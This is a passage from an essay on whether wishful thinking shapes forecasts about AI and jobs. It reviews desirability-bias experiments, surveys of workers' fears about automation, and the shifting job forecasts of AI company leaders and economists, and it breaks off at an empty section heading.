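Earlier experiments had often found no wishful thinking. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. Estimates were no higher when that colour would win the person money than when it would lose them money. In another experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Some would receive a prize if it did and others if it didn't, and all could earn money for accuracy. Those who wanted a large move did not think it more likely than the others did. A prize had a slight effect only in a test with short stories about two competitors.

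Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments available by 2007. Many used a deck of cards. The researcher tells people what share of the cards is marked and whether drawing a marked one would win or lose them something, and then asks whether a marked card will come up. The results depended on the kind of answer people gave:

| Type of answer | Events | Groups tested | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
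|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction | Games of chance | 12 | 841 | Moderate (odds ratio 2.26) |
| Probability or confidence | Games of chance | 9 | 286 | None (0.01 standard deviations) |
| Probability or confidence | Contests, markets and similar | 5 | 409 | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

The odds ratio would be about 2.26 if 60 percent of people predicted a marked card when it would win them money and 40 percent predicted one when it would lose them money. The effect tended to be largest when exactly half the cards were marked, so neither prediction was more likely to be right. Two people who agree that the chance is 50 percent can still make different predictions because they want different outcomes.

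The small effect in the bottom row is the closest of the three to a forecast about jobs, but it is the least certain because it comes from only five groups, whose results varied widely.

In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) explain the pattern as biased guessing. They suggest that people mostly assess the evidence fairly, but when it doesn't settle the question, they guess the outcome they want. In later experiments with trivia questions, people stood to win money if a particular one of two answers was correct. The possible winnings had almost no effect on their predictions unless the question was so hard that both answers seemed equally plausible.

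Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested wishful thinking about events that depend partly on knowledge and partly on luck. In their first study, 53 students each joined a blue or a yellow team of toy cars, inspected pairs of cars and predicted which car in each pair would win a race down a ramp. Wins earned points towards a snack. When the two cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75 percent of the time, while students on the blue team predicted a yellow win 43 percent of the time. When one car looked clearly faster, the gap was 8 percentage points or less.

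The researchers also expected more wishful thinking on tracks full of bumps and obstacles, where the slower car sometimes won by luck. They found no reliable difference between the tracks, and adding more obstacles in a second study did not change this result. People leaned towards their own team when the evidence was evenly balanced, whether or not luck played a large part in the race. This fits Engelmann and colleagues' finding about ambiguous patterns.

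Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little wishful thinking because they dealt almost entirely with gains. But the students with the toy cars showed the bias with only a snack to gain, and some of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's participants didn't show it even though they stood to lose money. The type of answer people give doesn't explain everything either. In the shock experiment, people also rated their confidence, with a financial incentive to be honest, and those ratings shifted about as much as their answers did. Together, the experiments make it hard to deny that wishes can influence predictions, but nobody has a reliable rule for when they will.

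### Whether people discount bad news

Forecasts about work also change as news arrives, and people who learn more from good news than from bad will drift towards optimism even if they start out neutral. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and others report that people do learn more from good news. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) describes the standard test. A person estimates their chance of suffering something like card fraud, learns how common it is among similar people, and later estimates again. In many such studies, people revised their estimates more when the event was less common than they had feared.

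Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this result is a statistical artefact. They compared people's revisions with those that probability theory would require, and in five experiments they found no optimistic bias. They add that every available method of analysis has important weaknesses, including the ones they used.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as bad news. Suppose a man puts his own risk of card fraud at 20 percent and the average person's at 40 percent, because he is careful with his card. He learns that the average is 30 percent. The usual scoring treats this as bad news, since 30 percent is higher than his estimate of his own risk. But fraud is rarer than he thought, so he should lower that estimate, to about 14 percent if he still thinks himself as careful as before. The scoring would count this sensible revision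 as a failure to learn from bad news.

Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that the bias survived under other definitions of good news. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* also supports Sharot, and it compares people's revisions with the standard from probability theory. Its 27 participants revised too little in both cases, falling short of the ideal by 5.5 points after bad news and by 3.5 after good news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports that revising too little is widespread. A pessimist about jobs who does so will also hold on to a forecast for too long.

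Then Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported the same lopsided revisions for events people feel neutral about. If people also revise more on learning that a neutral event is rarer than they thought, comfort can't explain the pattern. Garrett and Sharot repeated the test with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent, and did not find the pattern. They also argue that most analyses of Burton and colleagues' data fail to show it. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study, so the only check so far comes from one side of the dispute.

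Researchers still disagree about whether this effect exists, so it would be unwise to base a case about AI and jobs on it. Even if Sharot's side is right, the effect may not apply to forecasts about the whole workforce. Garrett and Sharot (2014) found that people's existing beliefs could explain their lopsided revisions about the population, and that only revisions about their own risk remained optimistic. The effect would then matter more for how workers rate the risk to their own jobs than for what they expect of the economy.

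### From the laboratory to forecasts about jobs

For most people, losing paid work is something to fear, as the shocks and losses were for Engelmann and colleagues' participants. The fear need not be great, since the prospect of losing 10p was enough to produce the bias. People who see AI mainly as a chance to get rich are more like the participants who stood to gain 50p, and the experiments give less reason to expect wishful thinking from them.

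The evidence about AI and jobs is also ambiguous, which seems to make wishful thinking easier. Anyone can look up whether farm employment fell in the twentieth century, so that question leaves no room for wishful thinking. But predicting whether AI will resemble the tractor or the spreadsheet is more like predicting a race between two evenly matched cars. A student who backed the wrong car found out within seconds, while a forecast for 2035 can go unchallenged for years, so the fear of being wrong or disappointed probably restrains forecasters less.

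Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect varied too much between their experiments to predict what it would be elsewhere, so nobody can correct an optimist's forecast by taking 8 points off it. Their participants also had only seconds to answer, with nothing to read and nobody to argue with. Someone thinking about AI has months, which is enough time to get better evidence, as the dot counters did, but also to collect arguments for a conclusion already chosen, as Kunda describes. The pattern experiments can't show which of these people will do. They also had no audience, whereas people who forecast in public may have a reputation or a salary to protect.

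Another difference is that the participants could do nothing about the shocks, but a worker can retrain or change employers. Someone who expects to keep working because they intend to retrain may be right.

People also differ in how biased they are. In experiments 2 to 4, those who showed a strong bias in one half of the trials tended to show it in the other half, and some leaned consistently towards the threatening answer. People who said they usually prepare for the worst showed somewhat less wishful thinking, though the link was weak. A gloomy forecast about AI can therefore also come from a wish to avoid disappointment.

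People who suspect such a bias in their own forecast can take two precautions based on this research. They can write down a probability before answering yes or no, since in games of chance wishes affected stated probabilities less than predictions. They can also decide what would count as bad news before the next employment figures come out, because in the studies Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgements reasoned better only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

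## Why workers rate their own jobs safer than other people's

In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of 2,001 American adults, 65 percent thought that robots and computers would probably or definitely do much of today's human work within 50 years (Fortune, 2016), but 80 percent expected their own job or profession to still exist in its current form then (Pew Research Center, 2016). Only 11 percent of workers were even somewhat concerned about losing their job to automation, and more of them worried about cheaper workers, bad management or trends in their industry. A Pew study the following year found the same contrast, and Aaron Smith, who led it, explained in Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017) that "for many people, this isn't real until it actually happens to them".

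### The polls in 2026

Americans have since become gloomier about both the economy and their own jobs. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seventy percent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025, and 7 percent expected an increase. Among the 800 who had jobs, 30 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent. The polling company Gallup, which asks about technology in general, found a similar rise. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers were worried, seven points more than a year earlier.

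Other polls also show pessimism about jobs across the economy. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that in June 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years and 5 percent expected more. Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) reports from a survey of more than 7,300 adults that people expect AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 83 percent of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, yet half of workers were highly confident that they could adapt their skills to changes in their current job.

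Most Americans do not share the economists' confidence that new jobs will replace the old ones. Any wishful thinking among the public mainly affects what people expect for themselves.

The contrast also appears in Germany. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, cite a survey in which 53.8 percent of Germans thought that structural change in the economy, driven by digital technology and other forces, would produce more losers than winners. Only 26.6 percent counted themselves among the losers.

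Part of the American gap comes from Quinnipiac's questions, one of which asked about "job opportunities for people" and the other about the respondent's present job becoming obsolete. If employers stop hiring but keep their existing staff, opportunities shrink without anyone's job becoming obsolete. This may be why the gap is so wide among Generation Z, the youngest adults in the poll. Eighty-one percent of them expected fewer opportunities, but only 26 percent of those with jobs were concerned about their own. Someone who was recently hired but whose friends are still looking for work could reasonably give both answers.

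Another part of the gap comes from surveying people who don't work. In December 2022, Pew asked 11,004 adults how much impact AI in the workplace would have over the next 20 years. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62 percent expected a major impact on workers generally and 28 percent expected one on themselves. These adults included retired people, who have no job for AI to affect. Among workers who gave a definite answer to both questions, the figures were 71 and 40 percent, which narrows the gap only from 34 points to 31.

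### Why the gap alone does not prove bias

Differences in risk can produce a large gap in a poll without any bias. Take 1,000 workers, of whom 200 do work that AI is likely to take over:

| Group | Workers | Chance of losing the job to AI | Expected job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Low risk | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |

The average risk is 12 percent, and 800 of the 1,000 face less than half that. If a pollster asked whether AI would eliminate jobs, all 1,000 could correctly say yes. Asked whether they were worried about their own jobs, perhaps only the other 200 would say yes. The poll would show a gap of 80 percentage points, twice the size of Quinnipiac's, without anyone being wrong.

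Workers do face different risks, and age is the simplest reason. A 63-year-old who will retire in two years can expect AI to transform work over the next 20 years and still expect it to have little effect on their own career.

Researchers can't show that workers are biased without knowing the true risks, which nobody knows yet. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a paper for the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, starts from this problem. The gap between how workers rate their own jobs and how they rate other people's would look the same whether they were correctly reporting lower risks or comforting themselves.

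Polls could better judge whether workers are too optimistic by asking for probabilities. Suppose each low-risk worker in the example puts their own risk at 2 percent and each high-risk worker says 20 percent. Their answers average 5.6 percent, less than half of the true 12 percent, so the workers as a group are too optimistic. Pollsters can make this comparison without knowing which individuals are wrong, but they need to know how many people eventually lose their jobs.

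Without that number, a researcher could also ask the same workers to estimate the average risk. If they put their own risk at 5.6 percent on average and the average worker's at 12 percent, the two estimates can't both be right. The second could still be the wrong one because, as Susskind points out, job losses make headlines and the new demand that offsets them is hard to trace.

Job losses so far don't settle which answer is wrong. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. In *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now* (Dixon 2026), he reports that about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while roughly 6 percent said they had found one that did not exist before AI. Dixon, who describes himself as an AI pessimist, was surprised by how few had lost a job. However, everyone in the survey was employed, so the 3 percent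 leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and was still out of work. Workers also can't always tell why an employer let them go. And the polls ask about the future, so the fact that a job still existed in 2026 doesn't show that a worker is wrong to fear for it in 2030.

Researchers can check some predictions about employment against outcomes, such as whether a job seeker finds work within a few months. Lergetporer and colleagues cite research by Mueller and others showing that job seekers overestimate their chances. This is evidence that people are too optimistic about finding a job, though not necessarily about keeping one. It also suggests that workers who lose a job to AI may expect to find another sooner than they will.

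### Ford's test

Because there is no benchmark, Ford compares heavy and light users of AI to see which group is more likely to apply its expectations about workers in general to itself. He considers three explanations for the gap between what people expect for other workers and what they expect for themselves, each with a different prediction.

- If people discount the risk to themselves because it seems abstract, then using AI should make it concrete. Heavy users should apply the general expectation to themselves more. Ford calls this salience, meaning how readily a risk comes to mind.
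- If people are engaged in motivated reasoning, heavy users have more material for it. They have watched AI make mistakes and can tell themselves that it could never do their job, so they should apply the general expectation to themselves less.
- If people simply have a fixed tendency to think that bad things happen to others, use should make no difference.

Ford used the answers of 5,145 workers in Pew's December 2022 survey. About a third were heavy users by his definition, meaning that they said they interacted with AI several times a day or almost constantly. He weighted the light users so that they matched the heavy users in age, income, education, industry and several other characteristics, and then estimated what share of each group expected a major impact on themselves:

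| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Do not expect a major impact on workers generally | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Expect a major impact on workers generally | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Difference | 40 points | 50 points |

Ford calls the bottom row, written as a fraction, the translation rate. A rate of 1 would mean that everyone who expected a major impact on workers also expected one on themselves, and that nobody else did. In this table the rate is 0.40 for light users and 0.50 for heavy users, though Ford's introduction gives 0.41 and 0.51. A difference this large between light and heavy users would rarely arise by chance. Ford concludes that salience explains the pattern, rather than motivated reasoning. He also thinks the rest of the workforce will come to see AI as heavy users do with more experience of it.

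That conclusion depends on what the survey questions meant. Ford describes the answers as "concern", but in the version of the question published by Pew Research Center (2023), Pew asked only how much impact AI in the workplace would have, not whether the impact would be good or bad. The question followed a sentence about employers using AI to hire staff, evaluate them and "even to do jobs humans used to do". When Pew did ask whether AI would help or hurt, 16 percent of adults expected it to help them more than it hurt them and 15 percent expected the opposite. Some heavy users who answered "major impact" may therefore have expected to benefit.

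Pew Research Center, analyzing the same survey as Ford, found that people in the industries most exposed to AI were less concerned than others about its effect on them personally. In Ford's results, information technology workers were about 16 points more likely than hospitality workers to expect a major impact on themselves. If information technology is one of the most exposed industries, this suggests that its workers expected AI to change their lives but were not especially afraid of it.

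"Heavy use" is also a loose description. Pew Research Center (2023) asked people how often they interacted with AI, in a question that began "Just your impression". ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the time, so many of those interactions would have been with spam filters, shopping recommendations and the like. Only about half of the adults surveyed could identify spam filtering as a use of AI, so two people with identical habits could have given quite different answers. Pew also found that people who know more about AI report more contact with it. Ford controlled for education and income but not for knowledge of AI, so some of his heavy users may be people who notice AI more.

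Heavy users may also have jobs that AI is more likely to affect, and so be right to expect more impact. Ford's main reply is that real exposure should raise expectations among all heavy users, but the top row of the table shows no difference. This reply is weak because people who think AI won't matter much to workers have little reason to expect a major impact on themselves, even in highly exposed jobs. Exposure should make a difference mainly among people who think AI is important, and Ford did find a difference in that group. He acknowledges that his data can't separate this explanation from salience.

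The result also doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people deceived themselves less when the evidence was clear. If using AI gives workers clearer evidence about what it can do, heavy users should be less prone to wishful thinking, which would produce Ford's result. Several of his explanations could be true at once, in which case the comparison would show only which effect was strongest.

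#### Newer evidence on people who use AI

More recent surveys ask directly about losing a job and also find more worry among frequent AI users. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* draws on four rounds of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Workers were also more fearful in occupations where AI could do more of the tasks, so their fears partly match estimated exposure.

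The Quinnipiac poll fits this pattern. Similar shares of white-collar and blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities (71 and 73 percent). But white-collar workers were more likely to be concerned about their own job (32 percent, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers) and to use AI at work (49 percent, compared with 18 percent). These groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

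Neither survey shows that using AI causes the fear. Workers who are already anxious may start using AI to avoid falling behind. In the Elon University survey, 30 percent of those who used chatbots or similar tools at work said an important reason was feeling that they had to keep up.

Whether the gap is closing, as Ford expects, depends on how one measures it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent. Over the same period, the gap Quinnipiac found between general pessimism and personal concern widened from 35 to 40 percentage points, which counts against Ford's prediction. But personal concern also rose from 38 to 43 percent of the level of general pessimism, which supports it. A single year is too short to settle the question.

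### Telling workers what experts think

Lergetporer and colleagues surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in the spring of 2022. Each chose an occupation from a list and estimated what percentage of its core tasks machines could do. The researchers compared these estimates with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The agency's experts had judged whether computers or computer-controlled machines could do each task entirely with the technology available in 2019.

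About two-thirds of the workers (67.5 percent) gave a figure that was too low and 21.4 percent gave one that was too high. The rest were within five percentage points. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the experts' figure for their occupation and asked everyone about the tasks in their own job:

| Share of the occupation's tasks that machines could do | Experts' figure (median) | Workers' guess for the occupation (median) | Guess for own job, not informed (average) | Guess for own job, informed (average) |
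|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 25% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Half or more | 75% | 30% | 30% | 43% |

The two groups gave similar guesses, so the larger error among people in the most threatened occupations, who were 45 points too low while the others were only 5 points too low, need not be a sign of denial. If everyone in Germany knew nothing about automation and guessed 25 percent, the people whose true figure was 75 would make the largest mistake, whether or not they were afraid. Workers in the threatened occupations were also slightly less confident in their answers, which suggests they were more unsure than determined to believe their jobs were safe.

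The uninformed workers also gave roughly the same figure for their own job as for their occupation, as far as one can compare an average with a median, so they were not claiming to be harder to replace than their colleagues. Other answers suggest that they saw their occupation as different from everyone else's. Of these workers, 66 percent thought that employees in general would need more training in future, but only 50 percent thought that people in their own occupation would.

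After seeing the experts' figure, workers in the more threatened occupations raised their estimate of the risk to their own job by 13 points and became more worried about their future at work. They also put their chance of taking a substantial training course within two years 4.6 points above the 37.6 percent that uninformed workers gave. On average, these workers did not dismiss the experts' figure, as someone protecting a comforting belief could have.

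They didn't accept it fully either. Across the whole sample, the uninformed workers' estimates for their own jobs were on average 25 points below the experts' figures for their occupations, and the information reduced this gap to about 18. An individual worker may have good reason to give a lower figure. A bank clerk who spends the day with difficult customers, for example, is harder to replace than one who processes forms. But other clerks should have jobs that are easier to automate than the average, so these differences should roughly cancel out over 3,012 people. The remaining 18-point gap means that either the workers were still too optimistic or the experts' figures were too high.

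The experts' figures could well have been too high for 2022. They are based on the assumption that workers spend equal time on each core task, and a list of core tasks can miss the small tasks that fill much of a working day. By now the figures are more likely to be too low for office work, because they are based on the technology of 2019, before ChatGPT. Either way, they are not predictions of job losses, since an employer may keep a clerk whose tasks a machine could do if the machine costs more or customers dislike it. In an earlier experiment, Golin and Rauh told people their probability of losing their job, which is closer to what workers worry about.

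Lergetporer and colleagues describe a study in which Arntz and colleagues told people that automation had not reduced total employment. This information made people less concerned about automation but did not change what they said they would do about work.

#### Forecasts with a date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people would worry more about automation if they were told it would come sooner. They gave 2,440 American adults a short text in which experts predicted that machines could replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060, while a fourth got no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated and said how worried they were.

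UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) gives two accounts of the result. One is that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and the other, more specific, is that only the group given the date 2060 became significantly more worried about losing work. Either way, the effects were small, and the date made no meaningful difference to when people expected job losses or to their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a warning about the next two years.

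That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A significant effect in one group and no significant effect in another doesn't show that the two groups differ, and people given the early dates were not significantly more or less alarmed than the rest. Wishful thinking could produce the same result, since a threat two years away is more frightening than one 36 years away and gives people a stronger reason to dismiss it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know whether people rejected the early date for everyone's jobs, as they should if they distrust the forecast, or mainly for their own, as they should if they are seeking comfort.

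### Comfort, ignorance, knowledge and distrust

The same reasoning suggests that distrust of experts is not the main cause of the gap in the polls. Americans have reasons for distrust, and only 5 percent in Quinnipiac's survey thought the people leading AI development represent their interests. But seven in ten Americans already expect AI to reduce job opportunities, which is roughly what the more pessimistic experts predict. Those who accept that forecast for the country but reject it for their own job must have another reason.

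Ignorance of the technology is a more likely explanation. People can form a view of the whole economy from the news, but they can't learn from it what AI will do to their own department. In Pew's 2022 survey, 22 percent of adults were unsure whether AI would do workers in general more good or harm, and 38 percent were unsure about its effect on themselves. People who were comforting themselves would be more likely to say they would be fine than that they were unsure. Ignorance also fits the German workers, who gave similar guesses whatever their occupation and changed them when they learned the experts' figure. It explains less well why their guesses were too low on average rather than scattered evenly around the truth.

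Workers' detailed knowledge of their own jobs could explain that, because they know about the exceptions and favours that a list of tasks leaves out. They may also know more about their employer. Makridis found that workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing were six to seven points less likely to fear losing their job to AI. Some may simply feel better, but others may have seen their employer retrain people before. However, this kind of knowledge is about the job as it exists today. A travel agent in 1998 could have accurately listed dozens of things that no website did for customers, but roughly half the jobs at travel agencies still disappeared.

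Workers may believe their jobs are safe partly because the belief is comforting, as the laboratory experiments suggest, but the survey results can mostly be explained without that motive. Workers in more exposed occupations are more afraid, people who use AI often are more afraid than people who don't, and the Germans in threatened occupations revised their views towards the bad news when they heard it. The best sign of real optimism is the 18-point gap that remained afterwards, but it counts as optimism only if the experts were right.

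Workers' predictions about their own jobs can be checked directly in 2031. In early 2026, about 19 percent of the workers Gallup surveyed said new technology was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Gallup interviews many of the same people repeatedly, so it could compare how many of that 19 percent lost their jobs with how many of the other 81 percent did.

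## Checking the interests and habits of expert forecasters

When workers misjudge the risk to their own jobs, the mistake mostly affects them. Other people rely on forecasts from company leaders and economists, who can gain or lose money, customers or standing by what they say. Four checks help to show whether such interests have influenced a forecast:

1. List what the forecaster would gain and lose from each possible answer, including the answers they didn't give.
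2. Find out whether the forecast changed when those gains and losses changed, and whether new evidence arrived at the same time.
3. Compare how the forecaster treats welcome and unwelcome evidence of similar quality.
4. If the forecaster says what would happen under different conditions, see whether the answers fit together.

A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive and the timing is suspicious. Treating evidence unevenly is a fault in reasoning, and if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

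### What company leaders gain from each answer

An alarming forecast can help an AI company by making its product sound valuable to investors and to employers who want to spend less on wages. In *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling*, Roytburg (2026) quotes the economist Robert Shiller as saying that media attention to how dangerously powerful a model is may help its maker sell more.

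The same forecast can also harm the company. In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that Dario Amodei sees himself as warning about job loss, but much of the public hears a threat because his company is building the technology that would cause it. Angry voters could bring heavy regulation or even nationalisation. A reassuring forecast lowers that risk but makes the product sound less revolutionary. The head of an AI company therefore has a commercial reason to give either answer, depending on whether investors or voters matter more at the time.

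Employers that buy AI have interests too. According to Rogelberg (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman has his own reason to say this, since it makes his product look less harmful, but Microsoft's former chief AI officer, Sophia Velastegui, makes a similar point. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), she calls AI a convenient explanation for job cuts and adds that the cuts help to pay for the AI.

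Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has always predicted that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. His consistency is weak evidence that his forecast is independent of his interests, because Nvidia has been selling chips to AI companies the whole time, so those interests haven't changed either.

### Altman's forecasts from 2014 to 2026

Altman has talked about AI and jobs long enough that readers can compare his forecasts with his interests. He has made forecasts about both the long run and the next few years.

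In 2014, according to Smith, Altman warned of a "new idle class" and discussed paying everyone a basic income. In 2021 he predicted that employers would eventually pay almost nothing for many types of work. He has sounded more cheerful since. He expected people to "find a lot of new things to do" (Fortune, 2023) and said in January 2025 that "we always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 he said that AI would never lead to a shorter working week, and predicted that people would be "much busier" than they expected even after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Tangermann, 2026).

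These statements contradict each other less than they seem. The early ones are about employment and pay, while most of the later ones are about having something to do. In 2024 Altman wrote that the new activities might not look like "real jobs" to people today. Someone could believe both that human labour will become nearly worthless and that people will keep busy. Much of his long-run optimism therefore supports only the weakest version of the claim that people will always have work.

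Altman's forecasts for the next few years changed more clearly. In August 2025 he said that some classes of jobs would "totally go away" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 he expected "a painful adjustment" and said he didn't think anyone knew what to do about the shifting balance between labour and capital (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). In late May he called himself "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, because he had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs forecasts*). He still thought customer support work would largely disappear (The Next Web, *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*). By July he was "pretty sure" that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty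 sure" AI is net job-creating*).

OpenAI's interests changed over the same period. Smith writes that nearly every recent poll showed Americans turning against AI. In a Pew survey that Roytburg cites, 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40 percent expected a negative one. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to go public. By Smith's reckoning, Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue and market value, so OpenAI may have wanted to present itself as the friendlier company. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, Altman criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses and said it should talk about personal freedom instead. He clearly thinks about how forecasts sound, though he may also believe the ones he makes.

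#### Could the evidence explain the change?

Altman's own explanation is that the losses he expected did not happen. Suppose he had once thought it equally likely that AI would or would not cause mass unemployment by 2030. If mass unemployment was coming, he might have put the chance of so little damage by mid-2026 at 30 percent. If it wasn't coming, he might have put that chance at 90 percent. Once the damage failed to appear, his estimate should have fallen by half:

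(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

An honest forecaster could therefore have changed his view as much as Altman did. But the same news is very weak evidence about work after superintelligence, because the labour market of 2026 might look much the same whether or not far better systems later replaced people. If the chance of seeing such a labour market were 80 percent if people were later replaced and 90 percent if they were not, his estimate that they would be replaced would fall only from 50 to 47 percent.

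Another way to separate evidence from interest is to look at people with different interests. According to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the consultancy EY-Parthenon found that in January 2025 about 46 percent of chief executives expected AI investment to cause large job cuts, but in May 2026 only 20 percent did. Most chief executives don't sell AI, so this change suggests that evidence had some effect on their views. In the same report, the economist David Autor suggests that technology leaders may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they expected, and also realised that it is bad business to say your product will destroy the economy.

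Altman's use of evidence is less convincing than his timing. He told his interviewer that he had let AI answer his messages, gone back to answering them himself, and concluded that people care about dealing with people. One executive's preference is weak evidence about everyone else's employment. If he held welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard, he would have to give as much weight to a story about one company that replaced its support staff and never missed them. His July claim also went beyond the evidence. The Decoder notes that no study had found a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole, which is a reason to doubt that AI has destroyed jobs on balance but doesn't suggest that it has created them.

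OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. It sensibly avoids treating AI exposure as a forecast of job losses. But readers can't know whether OpenAI would have published a study that put most of those jobs at risk.

#### The same checks on Anthropic

Anthropic faced similar pressures because it was also reportedly preparing a share sale. Amodei also sounded more hopeful in May 2026. But Axios reports that in the same week as Altman's reversal, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale". In June Amodei wrote that lasting job loss was still possible and that he had given his warnings so that governments and businesses could prepare.

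If a coming share sale were enough to make leaders reassuring, Anthropic's leaders should have followed OpenAI's more closely. Anthropic may profit from a reputation for candour, but if every possible forecast can be explained by some motive, no evidence could disprove the explanation.

People who make alarming forecasts can also be selective about evidence. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 employees in May 2026, and Axios reports that such layoffs encouraged the pessimists. But Meta also planned to spend at least $125 billion on AI that year, so it had a reason to save money whether or not AI could do the work. A pessimist who counts those layoffs as evidence should also count hiring at companies that use a lot of AI.

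Other company heads at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 disagreed with Amodei about how soon AI would take jobs (Kahn, 2026, *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs as fast as Amodei thinks*). They knew more than he did about how quickly their own companies were adopting AI, but they also had employees to reassure.

### What economists expect

Academic economists usually have less money at stake. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts for the American economy from five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

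Participants considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a person:

- **Slow progress:** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and outperforms all paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers.

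On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They answered before most of the advances of 2026, so they might now think rapid progress is more likely.

They also forecast employment in each scenario. The last column of the table gives their overall forecasts, which account for their uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

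| Economists' median forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 59.1% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Under moderate progress, they expected unemployment of 5 percent in 2030 and 6 percent in 2050.

Participation was about 62 percent in early 2026, so rapid progress would mean a fall of 7 percentage points by 2050. Some of that fall would happen anyway as the population ages. Karger and colleagues use the slow scenario to estimate what would happen if AI had little effect, and attribute the remaining 4.2 points to AI. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that comes to 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs.

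The survey has weaknesses. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and only two of the economists came from the especially well-known group. The prizes rewarded good explanations rather than accurate forecasts. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to make them more representative, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences between economists who spend eight hours on such a survey and those who don't.

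### Whether the economists' forecasts fit together

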